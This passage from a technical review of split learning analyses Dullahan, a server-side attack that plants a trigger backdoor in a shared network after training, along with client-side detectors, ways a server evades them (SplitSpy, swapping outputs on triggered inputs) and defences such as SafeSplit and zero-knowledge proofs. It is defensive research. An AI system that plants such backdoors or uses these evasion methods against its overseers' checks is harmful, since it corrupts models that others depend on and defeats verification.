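Pu and colleagues cite none of these three papers, although Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University co-wrote both Dullahan and the paper by Shen and colleagues. Dullahan's surrogate head and trigger embedding have no counterpart in those papers. The earlier attackers could put a trigger on an input and run it through layers they owned, while the server in U-shaped split learning has access to neither the input nor the classifier.

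The timing, however, favours the server. Earlier attackers had to plant a backdoor before the classifier existed and hope that it survived the victim's training. Dullahan's server waits until the client has finished training, when the outputs already fall into groups by class. Even without any labelled images, a server could still tie a different trigger to the centre of each group, much as Zhao and colleagues suggested for clients in vertical split learning.

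## How well Dullahan works, and what its experiments leave out

In Pu and colleagues' experiments, Dullahan made the model assign between 75% and 100% of triggered images to the target class, while main-task accuracy barely changed. Hiding the labels alone therefore doesn't prevent a backdoor. But the client's tail was as simple as possible, the images were small, and the server's auxiliary data came from the same collection as the client's, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against the hospitals and banks that might use split learning.

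### Results on three networks and three datasets

Pu and colleagues attacked three image networks: ResNet50, its variant ResNeXt50, and the older, simpler VGG16. They trained each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the main experiment, the server knew the structure of the client's head, which was the first ten layers of the two ResNets or the first five of VGG16. The trigger was a white square covering about 2% of the picture.

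The attack success rate (ASR) can change from one epoch of backbone retraining to the next, so Pu and colleagues averaged their results over epochs 6 to 10. This seems fair, because a real server couldn't see the ASR and so couldn't stop at the best epoch.

| Network | Dataset | Main-task accuracy before the attack | Main-task accuracy after the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | MNIST | 99.20% | 99.26% | 94.2% |
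| ResNet50 | Fashion-MNIST | 91.60% | 91.62% | 90.4% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 80.18% | 75.4% |
| ResNeXt50 | MNIST | 99.20% | 99.20% | 76.0% |
| ResNeXt50 | Fashion-MNIST | 90.50% | 90.48% | 81.3% |
| ResNeXt50 | CIFAR-10 | 83.00% | 81.95% | 79.4% |
| VGG16 | MNIST | 99.10% | 99.02% | 100% |
| VGG16 | Fashion-MNIST | 92.40% | 91.97% | 98.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 83.80% | 82.62% | 81.4% |

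Dullahan lowered accuracy by at most 1.18 percentage points, for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where the model made 1,738 mistakes on the 10,000 test images instead of 1,620. SFI, which Yu and colleagues designed for a server that has the labels, lowered accuracy by about five points on every dataset. Dullahan probably does less damage because it doesn't change the client's layers and trains the backbone to reproduce its earlier outputs on clean images.

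SFI and IBAS had higher success rates on CIFAR-10, although the networks were different. A 75% success rate would be enough for some purposes. For example, someone rejected by a door camera can try again in a slightly different pose, but the trigger might fail every time for some faces.

The CIFAR-10 models were not very accurate even before the attack. ResNet50 reached 81.3%, whereas the smaller ResNet18 that Yu and colleagues used reached 93.9%. One likely reason is that Pu and colleagues kept ResNet50's first layers, which are designed for large photographs and shrink a 32 × 32 picture to 8 × 8. A more accurate model would probably separate its outputs into cleaner groups, making the anchor easier to find, but Pu and colleagues did not test one.

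### What the success rate measures

Pu and colleagues don't explain how they measured the ASR. They may have put the white square on test pictures and run them through the client's real head, as would happen in use. Or they may have written the trigger embedding directly into the embeddings of clean test pictures. That would be a much easier test, because it wouldn't depend on the real head producing the values that the server predicted.

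The results suggest that Pu and colleagues tested the attack with real triggered pictures. The backbone is trained on embeddings that contain the trigger embedding, so writing the same values into test embeddings should give an ASR close to 100% in nearly every case, but most of the reported figures are well below that. Pu and colleagues also attribute some unstable results to differences between the surrogate and the client's head, which would hardly matter if the test bypassed the head.

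If so, the attack's weak point seems to be the server's prediction of the trigger embedding, which depends on the surrogate head. An ASR of 75% suggests that the server chose the right anchor but the backbone missed the trigger in about a quarter of the images. If the server had chosen the wrong anchor, nearly all triggered images would have gone to the wrong class, and the ASR would have been close to zero.

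Pu and colleagues don't say whether they left out test images that already belonged to the target class when they measured ASR. If they included those images, an ASR of 75.4% would drop only slightly, to about 73%, on the other nine classes.

They also don't say which class was the target or whether they tried more than one, which could matter much more. When Yu and colleagues tested SFI on every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, the ASR ranged from 52% to 99%. Dullahan could vary even more, because a surrogate that confuses two similar classes might lead the server to the wrong anchor.

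### The surrogate head and the number of trigger positions

When Pu and colleagues replaced the client's head in the trained ResNet50 with the surrogate, the network's accuracy was 55.48%, compared with 81.30% with the real head. With an untrained surrogate, it was 10.12%, about what guessing would give.

This partly answers the concern that the surrogate might swap classes without the discriminator noticing. Widespread swapping would have kept accuracy far below 55%.

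Pu and colleagues report this test only for ResNet50. They suggest that the attack was more stable on VGG16 because its simpler structure made the head easier to imitate. That is plausible, but they give no surrogate accuracy for VGG16 to support it.

They also varied the number of positions in the trigger embedding from 10 to 100. The effect on the ASR differed between networks and datasets:

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
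|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Rose up to 30 positions, fell between 50 and 80, then rose again | Mostly above 80% | About 75% throughout |
| ResNeXt50 | Varied between about 60.5% and 99.7% | Fell slightly as positions were added | Steady |
| VGG16 | Small changes | Small changes | Small changes |

Pu and colleagues think the results fluctuate because adding positions sometimes brings in values unrelated to the trigger. They also suggest that a white square stands out less in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where many pixels are already white. But VGG16 was stable on both datasets with the same square. Random variation between runs could also explain the fluctuations, and they don't report how much the results varied between repeated runs.

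A real server would have trouble choosing the number of positions. It can't measure the ASR without the client's head and tail, so it wouldn't know that a different setting could raise the ASR for ResNeXt50 on MNIST from 76.0% to 99.7%. Pu and colleagues used the default of 50 positions throughout the main experiment, so they did not inflate the results by picking the best setting for each row. Their statement that the lowest ASR is above 75% applies only to this default.

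### When the server does not know the client's network

In another set of tests, the server did not know the structure of the client's head and designed its own surrogate. Pu and colleagues ran these tests only on CIFAR-10. They placed the first cut after four, seven or ten layers in the ResNets, and after three, four or five layers in VGG16.

| Network | ASR | Largest loss of main-task accuracy |
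|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | About 70% | 3.0 points |
| ResNeXt50 | About 75% | 2.6 points |
| VGG16 | Slightly higher than with a known structure | 3.3 points |

These figures suggest that knowing the structure helps the server only a little, but Pu and colleagues also changed the length of the attack. They retrained the backbone for 20 epochs and averaged the results over epochs 16 to 20 instead of epochs 6 to 10. The extra training may have made up for a worse surrogate, and it may also have caused some of the additional accuracy loss.

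The position of the cut made little difference, as Pu and colleagues had argued. But even the deepest cut gave the client only ten of ResNet50's fifty layers. A client with more computing power could run many more, and the server would have to imitate a much deeper head.

### Adding noise to the training images

Pu and colleagues tested one defence, in which the client adds Gaussian noise (small random changes) to its training images. They tried two noise levels on CIFAR-10:

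| Noise level | Network | Accuracy without noise or attack | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with noise and attack | ASR without noise | ASR with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ResNet50 | 81.30% | 77.06% | 76.13% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.05 | ResNeXt50 | 83.00% | 80.80% | 79.31% | 79.4% | 70.6% |
| 0.05 | VGG16 | 83.80% | 82.16% | 80.73% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| 0.10 | ResNet50 | 81.30% | 74.30% | 72.80% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
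| 0.10 | ResNeXt50 | 83.00% | 77.01% | 75.32% | 79.4% | 68.5% |
| 0.10 | VGG16 | 83.80% | 77.37% | 76.91% | 81.4% | 77.8% |

The noise alone lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 7.0 points, more than the attack itself did in most cases. The noise lowered the ASR in three of the six tests, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. The backdoor still worked even after the largest reduction, from 79.4% to 68.5%.

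There was little reason to expect noise in the training images to stop Dullahan, because the server learns from whatever embeddings the client sent, once training is over. The noise may make those embeddings harder to imitate, but it doesn't remove the white square's effect on a picture at inference. Pu and colleagues didn't test any defence designed to find or remove backdoors.

The ASR can rise or fall by about ten points when the client adds noise, with no clear pattern, so some of that movement is probably ordinary variation between training runs. Differences of a few points in the main results, such as 75.4% for ResNet50 and 79.4% for ResNeXt50 on CIFAR-10, may therefore mean very little.

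### Conditions that helped the server

Pu and colleagues split each original training set between the client, which got 45,000 or 54,000 images, and the server, which got 5,000 or 6,000 as its auxiliary data. They did not vary the number of auxiliary images, so it is unknown how few Dullahan needs. Yu and colleagues tested SFI with far fewer images and varied the number on two datasets.

A server that collected its own images would probably get a worse surrogate. Suppose a hospital's scans are darker than the server's public scans. The discriminator can use any difference between the two sets of embeddings, including one caused by brightness. The surrogate would learn to cancel the brightness difference, which the client's head does not do, so it would predict less accurately how that head responds to a triggered scan.

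Different class proportions could cause a more serious error. Suppose 90% of the hospital's scans are healthy, but the server has equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans. To match the overall distribution of the hospital's embeddings, the surrogate would have to place 90% of the server's scans near the healthy group, including four fifths of the diseased ones. If "diseased" were the target class, most of the server's examples of it would land there, and the server would choose the wrong anchor. K-means also tends to split a very large group and merge small ones. A server that knew the true proportions could choose its images to match. The problem did not arise in the experiments because all three datasets have ten classes of equal or nearly equal size.

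The tail was one linear layer in every configuration, so the backbone produced the last values before the class scores. A trained network usually separates the classes best at that point. If the client kept more layers, the server would see outputs from earlier in the network, and K-means might no longer recover the classes.

Results are mixed on whether a deeper tail would protect the client from label inference. Liu and colleagues report that UnSplit, an early attack that infers labels from gradients, works mainly when the label owner's part of the network is shallow, for example one layer deep. They also report that ExPLoit, which also matches gradients, remains effective against networks with several layers. Dullahan relies on clustering instead, so neither result shows how well it would work against a deeper tail. Clients might well keep a deeper tail in practice. The usual version of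 VGG16 ends in three fully connected layers, and the client kept the last five layers in Miao and colleagues' language-model tests.

The experiments also don't cover the kinds of task that motivate the attack. Pu and colleagues write about face recognition, which may involve thousands of people with only a few pictures of each, and about financial institutions, whose data is often in tables. By contrast, SFI worked on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With that many classes or more, Dullahan's server would have to find many more groups, with fewer examples in each. Liu and colleagues include Dullahan in their survey of split learning for language models, but all the evidence for it comes from image classifiers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words, so finding one group per class would be far harder.

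Pu and colleagues also describe a setup with one client, whereas Yu and colleagues tested SFI with ten. If several clients take turns training, the head changes as it passes from one to the next, so the embeddings that Dullahan's server records in the last epoch come from slightly different heads. The surrogate would have to approximate a mixture of them.

The trigger may need careful placement. Dullahan writes the trigger values into fixed positions, which largely correspond to one part of the picture. An accomplice who holds up a white square in front of a camera can't place it to the exact pixel. Pu and colleagues report no tests in which the square moved, changed size or appeared under different lighting.

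### Replications and later attacks

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Dullahan, or a later server-side backdoor attack on split learning that works without the client's labels. Pu and colleagues reported the same main results in the first version of their paper, from May 2024, and in the renamed version. Surveys have repeated the findings without new tests. *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, for example, credits Dullahan with high attack success and no loss of model utility. Pu and colleagues' main table roughly supports this, but their other tests found accuracy losses of up to 3.3 points.

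Independent tests of Dullahan would be especially useful because different researchers have gotten very different results from other attacks in this field. SFI reduced main-task accuracy far more when Xi and colleagues ran it than in the original paper, and VILLAIN barely worked in BVBench. Yu and colleagues published their code for SFI, but the Dullahan paper doesn't link to any. Anyone rebuilding Dullahan would also have to correct a mistake in the description of the VGG16 tests, which pairs each cut with a surrogate whose output has the wrong shape. The numbering is probably off by one, because shifting it makes all three shapes fit.

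More recent work on backdoors in U-shaped split learning has looked mainly at malicious clients. *SecureSplit* (2026) adapts its defence to the U-shaped arrangement, but the defence filters the embeddings that clients send to the server, so it relies on an honest server. *ZORRO* (2025) also assumes that the attacker controls only clients. It rules out collusion between them and the server, arguing that the server's reputation would suffer if an attack became public. This argument is reasonable for a well-known cloud company, but it depends on somebody finding the backdoor, which is hard when everything the server sends during training is correct.

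## What a client can check when the server may be malicious

A client in U-shaped split learning sees only the outputs and gradients that the backbone returns, not the backbone itself. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify training as one of the method's main weaknesses. Researchers have proposed several tests that a client can run on the gradients. These tests detect servers that steer the client's head during training, but they don't detect the Dullahan attack, because it changes nothing until training is over.

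### Batches with deliberately wrong labels

In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) presented what they believed was the first test a client can use to check for a malicious server. It was designed to detect feature-space hijacking, in which the server ignores the agreed task in order to recover the client's images. The client occasionally assigns random labels to a batch. If the server is honest, the gradients for that batch work against what the head has learned, so they differ from the usual gradients in length and direction. A hijacking server's gradients don't depend on the labels, so they show no such difference.

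The client puts the gradients from wrong-label batches in a set F. It divides the ordinary gradients at random into R₁ and R₂, which together make up R. For two sets, θ is the angle between their sums and d is the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F,R) · d(F,R) − θ(R₁,R₂) · d(R₁,R₂)] / [d(F,R) + d(R₁,R₂) + ε]

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Comparing R₁ with R₂ shows how much ordinary gradients differ by chance. The logistic function σ then turns S into a score between 0 and 1, which was σ(7S) in the experiments.

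Suppose θ(R₁,R₂) is 0.4 radians and d(R₁,R₂) is 0.1. If the wrong labels give θ(F,R) = 1.5 and d(F,R) = 0.8, S is about 1.29 and the score is above 0.999. If they instead give θ(F,R) = 0.5 and d(F,R) = 0.1, S is 0.05 and the score is 0.59, which suggests hijacking.

Erdoğan and colleagues gave wrong labels to a tenth of the batches and set the threshold at 0.9. Their fast rule raises an alarm at the first score below the threshold, after a short initial period. Their voting rule averages the scores in groups of five and raises an alarm if most of the averages are too low. Both rules caught the hijacking server in all 100 runs on every dataset, within the first epoch. They differed in speed and in how often they accused an honest server:

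| Dataset | False alarms, fast rule | Share of the epoch before detection, fast rule | False alarms, voting rule | Share of the epoch before detection, voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

A client that wants to protect its images needs to detect an attack early, because it can't take back what the server has already reconstructed. The slower detection rule makes more sense against a backdoor, since the client can discard the model and start again.

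The test increased the time for an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds. The client discards the updates from batches with wrong labels. The server still trains on those batches, but accuracy did not consistently fall.

These experiments used label-sharing split learning, but the test should also work when the client keeps its labels, because the wrong labels affect ∂L/∂o and an honest server has to pass that effect back in ∂L/∂e. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend the U-shape because a server that can't see the error rate will find it harder to spot the wrong-label batches. It may not be much harder, though, because ∂L/∂o usually gets longer when a label contradicts the prediction, and the server can measure its length.

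SplitGuard assumes that only a server with the labels can mix the honest loss into its attack. A server in U-shaped split learning can do it too, because it can compute the correct ∂L/∂e from the gradient the client sends. In tests where the client shared its labels, SplitGuard still caught every server that averaged the honest and attack losses.

A more careful server can escape detection. *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, NDSS 2023) describes an attack called SplitSpy, in which the server also trains an honest model and uses it to find the examples whose labels look most wrong. These make up 10% to 40% of the examples, depending on the model's accuracy. The server returns honest gradients for them and hijacking gradients for the rest, so the client sees the difference it expects. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of celebrity faces, SplitSpy's scores were indistinguishable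 from those of an honest server. For clients that keep their labels, Fu and colleagues argue that the attack would work if the server first inferred the labels by matching gradients, but they did not test this.

### Comparing gradients within a batch

In Gradients Scrutinizer, the test that Fu and colleagues propose instead, the client doesn't alter the training. When a network learns to classify, two pictures of cats tend to produce more similar gradients than a cat and a ship. Under hijacking, this difference should largely disappear. At each step, the client computes the cosine similarity (which is 1 when two gradients point the same way) for every pair of examples in the batch. It then takes three measurements:

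- The gap G is the average similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs.
- The fitting error E shows how far the two averages stray from a smooth curve over time. Hijacking uses adversarial training, which is less stable than ordinary training.
- The overlap V is the shared part of the two ranges of similarities, divided by their combined extent.

The client combines them into

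score = σ(6 · (Ĝ · Ê · V̂ − 0.8))

where Ĝ rises with the gap, and Ê and V̂ rise as the error and the overlap shrink. A score below 0.49 indicates hijacking. Fu and colleagues chose these settings on Fashion-MNIST and kept them for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. On all four datasets, the client detected feature-space hijacking at step 59, the earliest point at which the test could give a decision. It also detected SplitSpy on CIFAR-10. The main results are curves of the score over time, without a false-alarm rate over repeated runs like SplitGuard's.

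Fu and colleagues also offer a proof that hijacking gradients have the same average for every class, reasoning that the hijacking loss contains no labels. The proof has a gap because the loss depends on the embedding. Embeddings of cats and ships differ, so their average gradients can differ too. The evidence for the test therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

Fu and colleagues also tested servers that knew about the client's test and tried to make their gradients depend on the labels. One server sent a mixture of 80% honest and 20% hijacking gradients, which is close to what a U-shaped server would do if it added a steering term to the correct ∂L/∂e. On MNIST and CelebA, this mixture looked honest at first. But the honest gradients shrank as the model learned, so the hijacking part came to dominate and the client detected it. A server could try to avoid this by shrinking its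 steering term at the same rate, but they do not appear to have tested that.

A client in U-shaped split learning has its own labels and a gradient for each example, which is all the test requires. However, Fu and colleagues tested only networks split into two parts, and only attacks that reconstruct images.

### Comparing gradients with a rehearsal

Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, did test a backdoor attack, the first one by Yu's group, in which the server makes the client's head imitate a surrogate that responds to a trigger. Before the real training, the client trains the entire network by itself on 1% of its data, with its own stand-in for the server's layers. This takes seven to nine batches and gives it a small collection of honest gradients. During the real training, it compares each gradient from the server with this collection, using a standard method called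 the local outlier factor:

LOF(g) = (average density around g's neighbours) / (density around g)

The density is high where gradients lie close together. A value near 1 means the density around g is similar to that around its neighbours, and a larger value means g is more isolated than they are. The client raises an alarm when most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

The client detected the backdoor attack in all 100 runs on each of four datasets, at about the tenth step, as soon as it had ten gradients to judge. It wrongly flagged an honest server in 2% of runs on CIFAR-10, 14% on CIFAR-100, and none on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Using more data for the rehearsal removed these false alarms.

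The client needs to know the whole network's structure and be able to run it, at least briefly. When Erdoğan and colleagues gave the client a smaller network than the real one, it still caught every hijacking attack. But they used 75% of the client's data for the rehearsal, and the false alarm rate was still 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100. A client that can train a whole network on that much of its data has less reason to use split learning.

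A late attack is a bigger problem because honest gradients change during training. Those from a later epoch may look like outliers next to those collected in the first. SFI, the second attack by Yu's group, begins with a period of honest training, and by the time it starts steering the head, honest gradients could already be setting off false alarms for the client.

A client that keeps its labels should still be able to run this check, because the rehearsal takes place on its own machine and the algorithm makes sending labels optional. The main results don't separate clients that keep their labels from clients that send them.

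The U-shape also allows a more direct test, which none of these papers uses. The client sees the backbone's outputs, so it can measure how o changes when it moves e slightly in a random direction v. For an honest server and a small h, the chain rule requires

∂L/∂e · v ≈ ∂L/∂o · [f_s(e + hv) − f_s(e)] / h

The client knows or can request every quantity in this formula, which would no longer hold if the server added a steering term. The check requires the server to answer both queries with the same weights, and a malicious server might notice that the two embeddings are nearly identical and behave honestly for those queries. This check is a suggestion based on the mathematics and has no experimental support.

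### Why these tests miss Dullahan

Every test above relies on the messages the client receives during training. Dullahan's messages are exactly those of an honest server, so any such test, however sensitive, will flag Dullahan only as often as it flags an honest server. SplitGuard's voting rule, for example, would flag Dullahan in about 2% of runs on CIFAR-10, which is the rule's false-alarm rate.

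Pu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that clients need to examine the server's network after training, but the only defence they tested was adding noise to the training images. The checks below have not been tested against their attack, Dullahan. They come from reasoning about the attack or from work on ordinary networks.

### Checks after training

As soon as training ends, the client can send the server some embeddings and store the outputs, then send the same embeddings again later. If the backbone hasn't changed, the outputs should match, apart from small rounding differences between machines. With ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, an embedding and its output take up about 74 KB, so a thousand pairs need about 74 MB.

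The client should compare the new outputs with the old ones rather than rely on accuracy, which Dullahan barely changes. The attack keeps the outputs on clean embeddings close, but not identical, to the old ones. Pu and colleagues don't report how far the outputs moved.

The embeddings should come from images that the client kept out of training. Dullahan's retraining preserves the outputs for the recorded training embeddings, so those would show the smallest change. The server could also recognise the training embeddings and answer with a saved copy of the original backbone. A mismatch wouldn't prove an attack, since compressing the server's model to save memory would also cause one.

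The client can require the server to commit to the backbone's weights by sending a cryptographic hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The client should ask for the hash as soon as training ends, because the server needs time after training to prepare a backdoored version. If the server later hands over the backbone or lets an auditor inspect it, the hash shows whether the weights are still the same. But it doesn't show which weights the server uses to answer a request.

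**Searching for the trigger.** Neural Cleanse, a well-known method from 2019, looks for backdoors by trying to rebuild the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets where the pattern covers the picture, by minimising

L(F((1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ Δ), t) + λ · |m|

over many clean pictures x. The first term is small when the pattern sends the pictures to class t, and the second is small when the pattern covers little of the picture. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

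A U-shaped client could run this search without having the backbone. The search needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the four messages of a training step supply if both parties keep their weights fixed. Dullahan's small white square is the kind of trigger the method looks for. But the search takes a lot of traffic. At 1,000 steps per class, ten classes would need 10,000 steps, about as many as 14 epochs of training on 45,000 images in batches of 64. A face-recognition model with thousands of people would need far more. The server would also notice a client asking for gradients after training and could answer from a clean copy of the backbone.

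**Watching the outputs.** Dullahan's anchor is the centre of the target class's group of outputs, whereas genuine outputs are scattered around that centre. Because the client has the labels, it can compute each class's average output without the server's cooperation and treat any output unusually close to an average as suspicious. An attacker who expected this check could target a variety of genuine outputs instead of the centre.

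**Repairing the backbone.** If the server hands over the backbone, the client can retrain it on clean, labelled data (fine-tuning) or remove neurons that do little on clean inputs (pruning), since the backdoor may depend on those neurons. The client has the data to do this, but it used split learning to avoid needing the computing power.

Retraining only the tail would take much less computation. Tajalli and colleagues weakened a backdoor by retraining the final layer, but that would probably be less effective against Dullahan. If triggered outputs fall in the middle of the target class's genuine outputs, any tail that classifies the genuine outputs correctly will also assign the triggered ones to that class.

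### A server that replaces outputs needs no backdoor

One objection to Dullahan's threat model, again based on reasoning and not on an experiment, is that the server doesn't need to hide a backdoor in the weights. While it runs the backbone, it can return any output it likes. It could train a small detector to tell clean embeddings from copies containing the trigger embedding, and run it on every request. When the detector found the trigger, the server would return a stored output from the target class. It would send all other requests through the original backbone.

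The server would still need a surrogate head and some examples of the target class, so this replaces only the last of Dullahan's four stages. But main-task accuracy would stay the same except where the detector raised a false alarm. Repeated queries on clean embeddings would show no change, and the hash of the weights would still match.

A backdoor in the weights matters most when the server can't freely change how it handles requests. If the server hands over the backbone, the backdoor goes with it, but a trigger detector in the server's software stays behind. An auditor who read that software would find the detector, whereas backdoored weights look like any others. If the server has to show that its answers come from weights it has committed to, only a backdoor planted before the commitment will work. A backdoor in the weights also matters if the attacker is an intruder or employee who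 can replace a file once but can't change how the server handles requests.

A client can partly guard against both kinds of attack by checking predictions with its own model. In the SplitGuard paper, Erdoğan and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the client's embeddings to see whether poor accuracy would expose a hijacking server. It didn't, but a client could still use such a classifier to check predictions, since the server has no control over it. On MNIST the classifier was 92% accurate, compared with 98% for the full network, so a disagreement between the two would be worth investigating. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 28%, compared with 52%, and would disagree too often to be useful.

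### Proofs that the server computed correctly

A more complete check is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server convince the client that it carried out a particular computation without revealing the weights. For each prediction, the server would prove that o = f_s(e) for the weights it committed to, so it could not substitute a different output.

The client also needs to know that the committed weights are clean. The server would have to prove every training update, from agreed starting weights to the committed ones. The client can check these proofs against its own records, because it supplied the data for each update, e and ∂L/∂o. Proofs of training would stop a server from planting a backdoor before it commits, but the client would still need proofs of prediction to stop Dullahan, in which the server trains honestly and changes the weights later. With both, the server could not produce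 a valid proof for an altered backbone.

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes proofs of this kind for a network split into two parts. The proofs cover the forward pass on both sides and the backward pass on the server. *ZORRO* uses proofs in the other direction, from clients to the server. A U-shaped version would need a different backward proof, one that starts from the client's gradient instead of a loss the server computes.

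The main obstacle is the time the server needs to generate proofs, although estimates vary widely. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second of proving per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters and batches of 64. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, another proof system, takes 882 seconds per step for a version of the VGG-11 image network of about the same size. With batches of 16, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 3,125 steps, which Kaizen would need about 32 days to prove. The client needs only 130 milliseconds to check each proof.

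*zkLLMPoT* certifies the outcome of training instead of proving each step, and generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for a much larger model. How well such a certificate protects against a backdoor depends on what it covers. If it showed only that the model performs well on the training data, Dullahan's backbone would also pass.

A trusted auditor is a more efficient alternative to a zero-knowledge proof. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the training and checks that the results agree, which requires both sides to control the rounding differences between their machines. The paper reports that this method is about 220 times as efficient as the zero-knowledge proof for VGG-11. In split learning, the auditor would see the client's embeddings, and an attacker can often reconstruct the images from these, so the client would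 have to trust a second organisation with its data.

Proofs of predictions should take less computation than proofs of training steps, because they cover only the forward pass, but they could still be too slow for a door camera. The client could instead store the server's signed outputs and demand proofs for some of them afterwards. If it chose 1% of predictions at random, an accomplice who used the trigger once would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. The client would do better to choose the predictions an attacker would want to falsify, such as those that identify someone as the head of security.

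## Malicious clients whose labels the server cannot check (2025)

Keeping labels on the client in U-shaped split learning protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from checking whether the labels are true. A backdoor that one client plants passes to the others along with the model. In February 2025, Rieger and colleagues presented SafeSplit, a defence in which the server looks for signs of a backdoor in its own backbone. Later that year, some of the same researchers published *ZORRO*, a defence in which the clients check for backdoors and prove that they ran the checks.

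### What a dishonest client can do

Suppose ten firms train a face-recognition model together, and one of them wants the model to identify anyone next to a white square as another firm's head of security. It can use the usual method of adding the square to some of its own pictures and relabelling them as that person. It doesn't need a surrogate head or a target anchor, because it has the pictures, the labels and both ends of the network.

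The server receives only the embedding e and the gradient ∂L/∂o for each picture. The gradient for a relabelled picture pushes the backbone towards the false class, but so would the gradient for a genuine picture of the head of security that the model currently gets wrong. If the client shared its labels, the server would receive the false label and could look for embeddings that don't fit it.

In principle, a U-shaped server could recover some of this evidence through label inference. The gradient reflects the label the client used, and a surrogate tail applied to o shows what the model predicts. A client whose labels often contradicted the predictions would look suspicious. This idea is untested, and it would require the server to attack the privacy of every client, including honest ones.

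The client also computes the loss, so it can add its own terms, for example to make its updates look ordinary. It can scale the gradients it sends up or down. After its turn, it can alter its head and tail before passing them on.

The next client then starts from that head and tail, and from a backbone that the dishonest client's gradients have changed. Honest training doesn't reliably remove the backdoor, because the honest clients have no pictures with the square, so nothing in their data contradicts it. In an experiment by Rieger and colleagues, malicious clients who tried to make a model swap two entire classes of CIFAR-10 succeeded only 22.7% of the time on average, because the honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled pictures of both classes, which contradicted the swap. With a red rectangle as the trigger, two malicious clients out of ten achieved an ASR of 100%.

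### Why the server can't simply compare the clients

In federated learning, all clients start a round from the same model, so the server can compare their changes and leave out the outliers. In split learning, each client starts where the previous one stopped, so even two clients with identical data would change the model differently.

The server also can't wait until the end of a round to act. If the third of ten clients plants a backdoor, the seven clients after it continue training a poisoned model, and the server would have to discard their work. Repeating the round might not help, since another malicious client that behaved well the first time could attack during the repeat.

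Rieger and colleagues adapted three defences from federated learning to split learning. Two of them, KRUM and FreqFed, look for unusual updates, and the third limits the size of updates and adds noise. In a test with uneven data, SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate to zero, but none of the three adapted defences did.

### Two scores for each backbone

SafeSplit runs after each client's turn, before the next client starts. The server keeps the last N backbones, where N is the number of clients, and gives each of them two scores.

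The first score compares what the clients changed. If B_t is the backbone after turn t, the server computes

S_t = DCT_low(B_t − B_{t−1})

DCT stands for discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of cosine waves. JPEG compression does the same with blocks of pixels. For an update U with M rows and K columns, the strength of the wave with frequencies k and l is proportional to

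Σ_m Σ_n U(m, n) · cos(kπ(2m + 1)/2M) · cos(lπ(2n + 1)/2K)

Low frequencies describe broad patterns across the grid, and the server keeps only those. It then measures how far each update is from the others and adds up the smallest N/2 + 1 distances:

E_t = Σ ‖S_t − S_i‖, over the N/2 + 1 closest i

An unusual update gets a high score. The score counts only the closest updates, so a malicious client cannot make an honest update look distant by submitting an extreme one.

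After a rollback, B_{t−1} must be the backbone that the client started from. If it were the rejected backbone, the next honest client's update would include the removal of the backdoor and so would look unusual.

Rieger and colleagues chose low frequencies because earlier research found that these change most when a network learns something new. A backdoor contradicts what the model has learned from honest clients, so it should require large low-frequency changes. The theory behind this is fairly weak, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and it isn't clear what a broad pattern across a weight matrix means. The clients' updates are still comparable because all clients inherit the same order, but the evidence for the score comes from the experiments.

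The second score measures rotation. The server arranges the backbone's weights in a matrix and gives each weight two coordinates. It gets the x-coordinates, B_t^x, by multiplying the matrix by its row averages, and the y-coordinates, B_t^y, by multiplying it by its column averages. It then computes

θ_t = arctan(B_t^x, B_t^y)

RD_t = (θ_t − θ_{t−1}) / 2π

R_t = Σ |RD_t − RD_i|, over the N/2 + 1 closest i

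θ_t is the angle of each point from the x-axis, and RD_t is how far the points turned during one client's training, as a fraction of a full circle. R_t is high if they turned by an unusual amount.

The conference paper gives a different formula, which computes the angle between two successive backbones as the arccosine of their cosine similarity. Rieger and colleagues call this an accident and correct it in the full version, so anyone who implements SafeSplit from the conference paper will get a different score from the one defined in the full version.

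If the multiplication in the corrected formula is element by element, as the description suggests, each weight is a factor in both of its coordinates and cancels out of their ratio, except for its sign. The angle then depends mostly on the row and column averages. Rieger and colleagues say that the measure is robust to changes of scale, such as a different learning rate. This is true when the whole backbone is scaled by the same factor, but a client that enlarges its gradients enlarges only its update, which changes the angles.

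A backbone passes if it is among the N/2 + 1 lowest on both scores, and the server returns to the most recent one that passes. At least one always passes, because two groups of N/2 + 1 drawn from the same N backbones must overlap, by at least two members when N is even.

### A rollback with four clients

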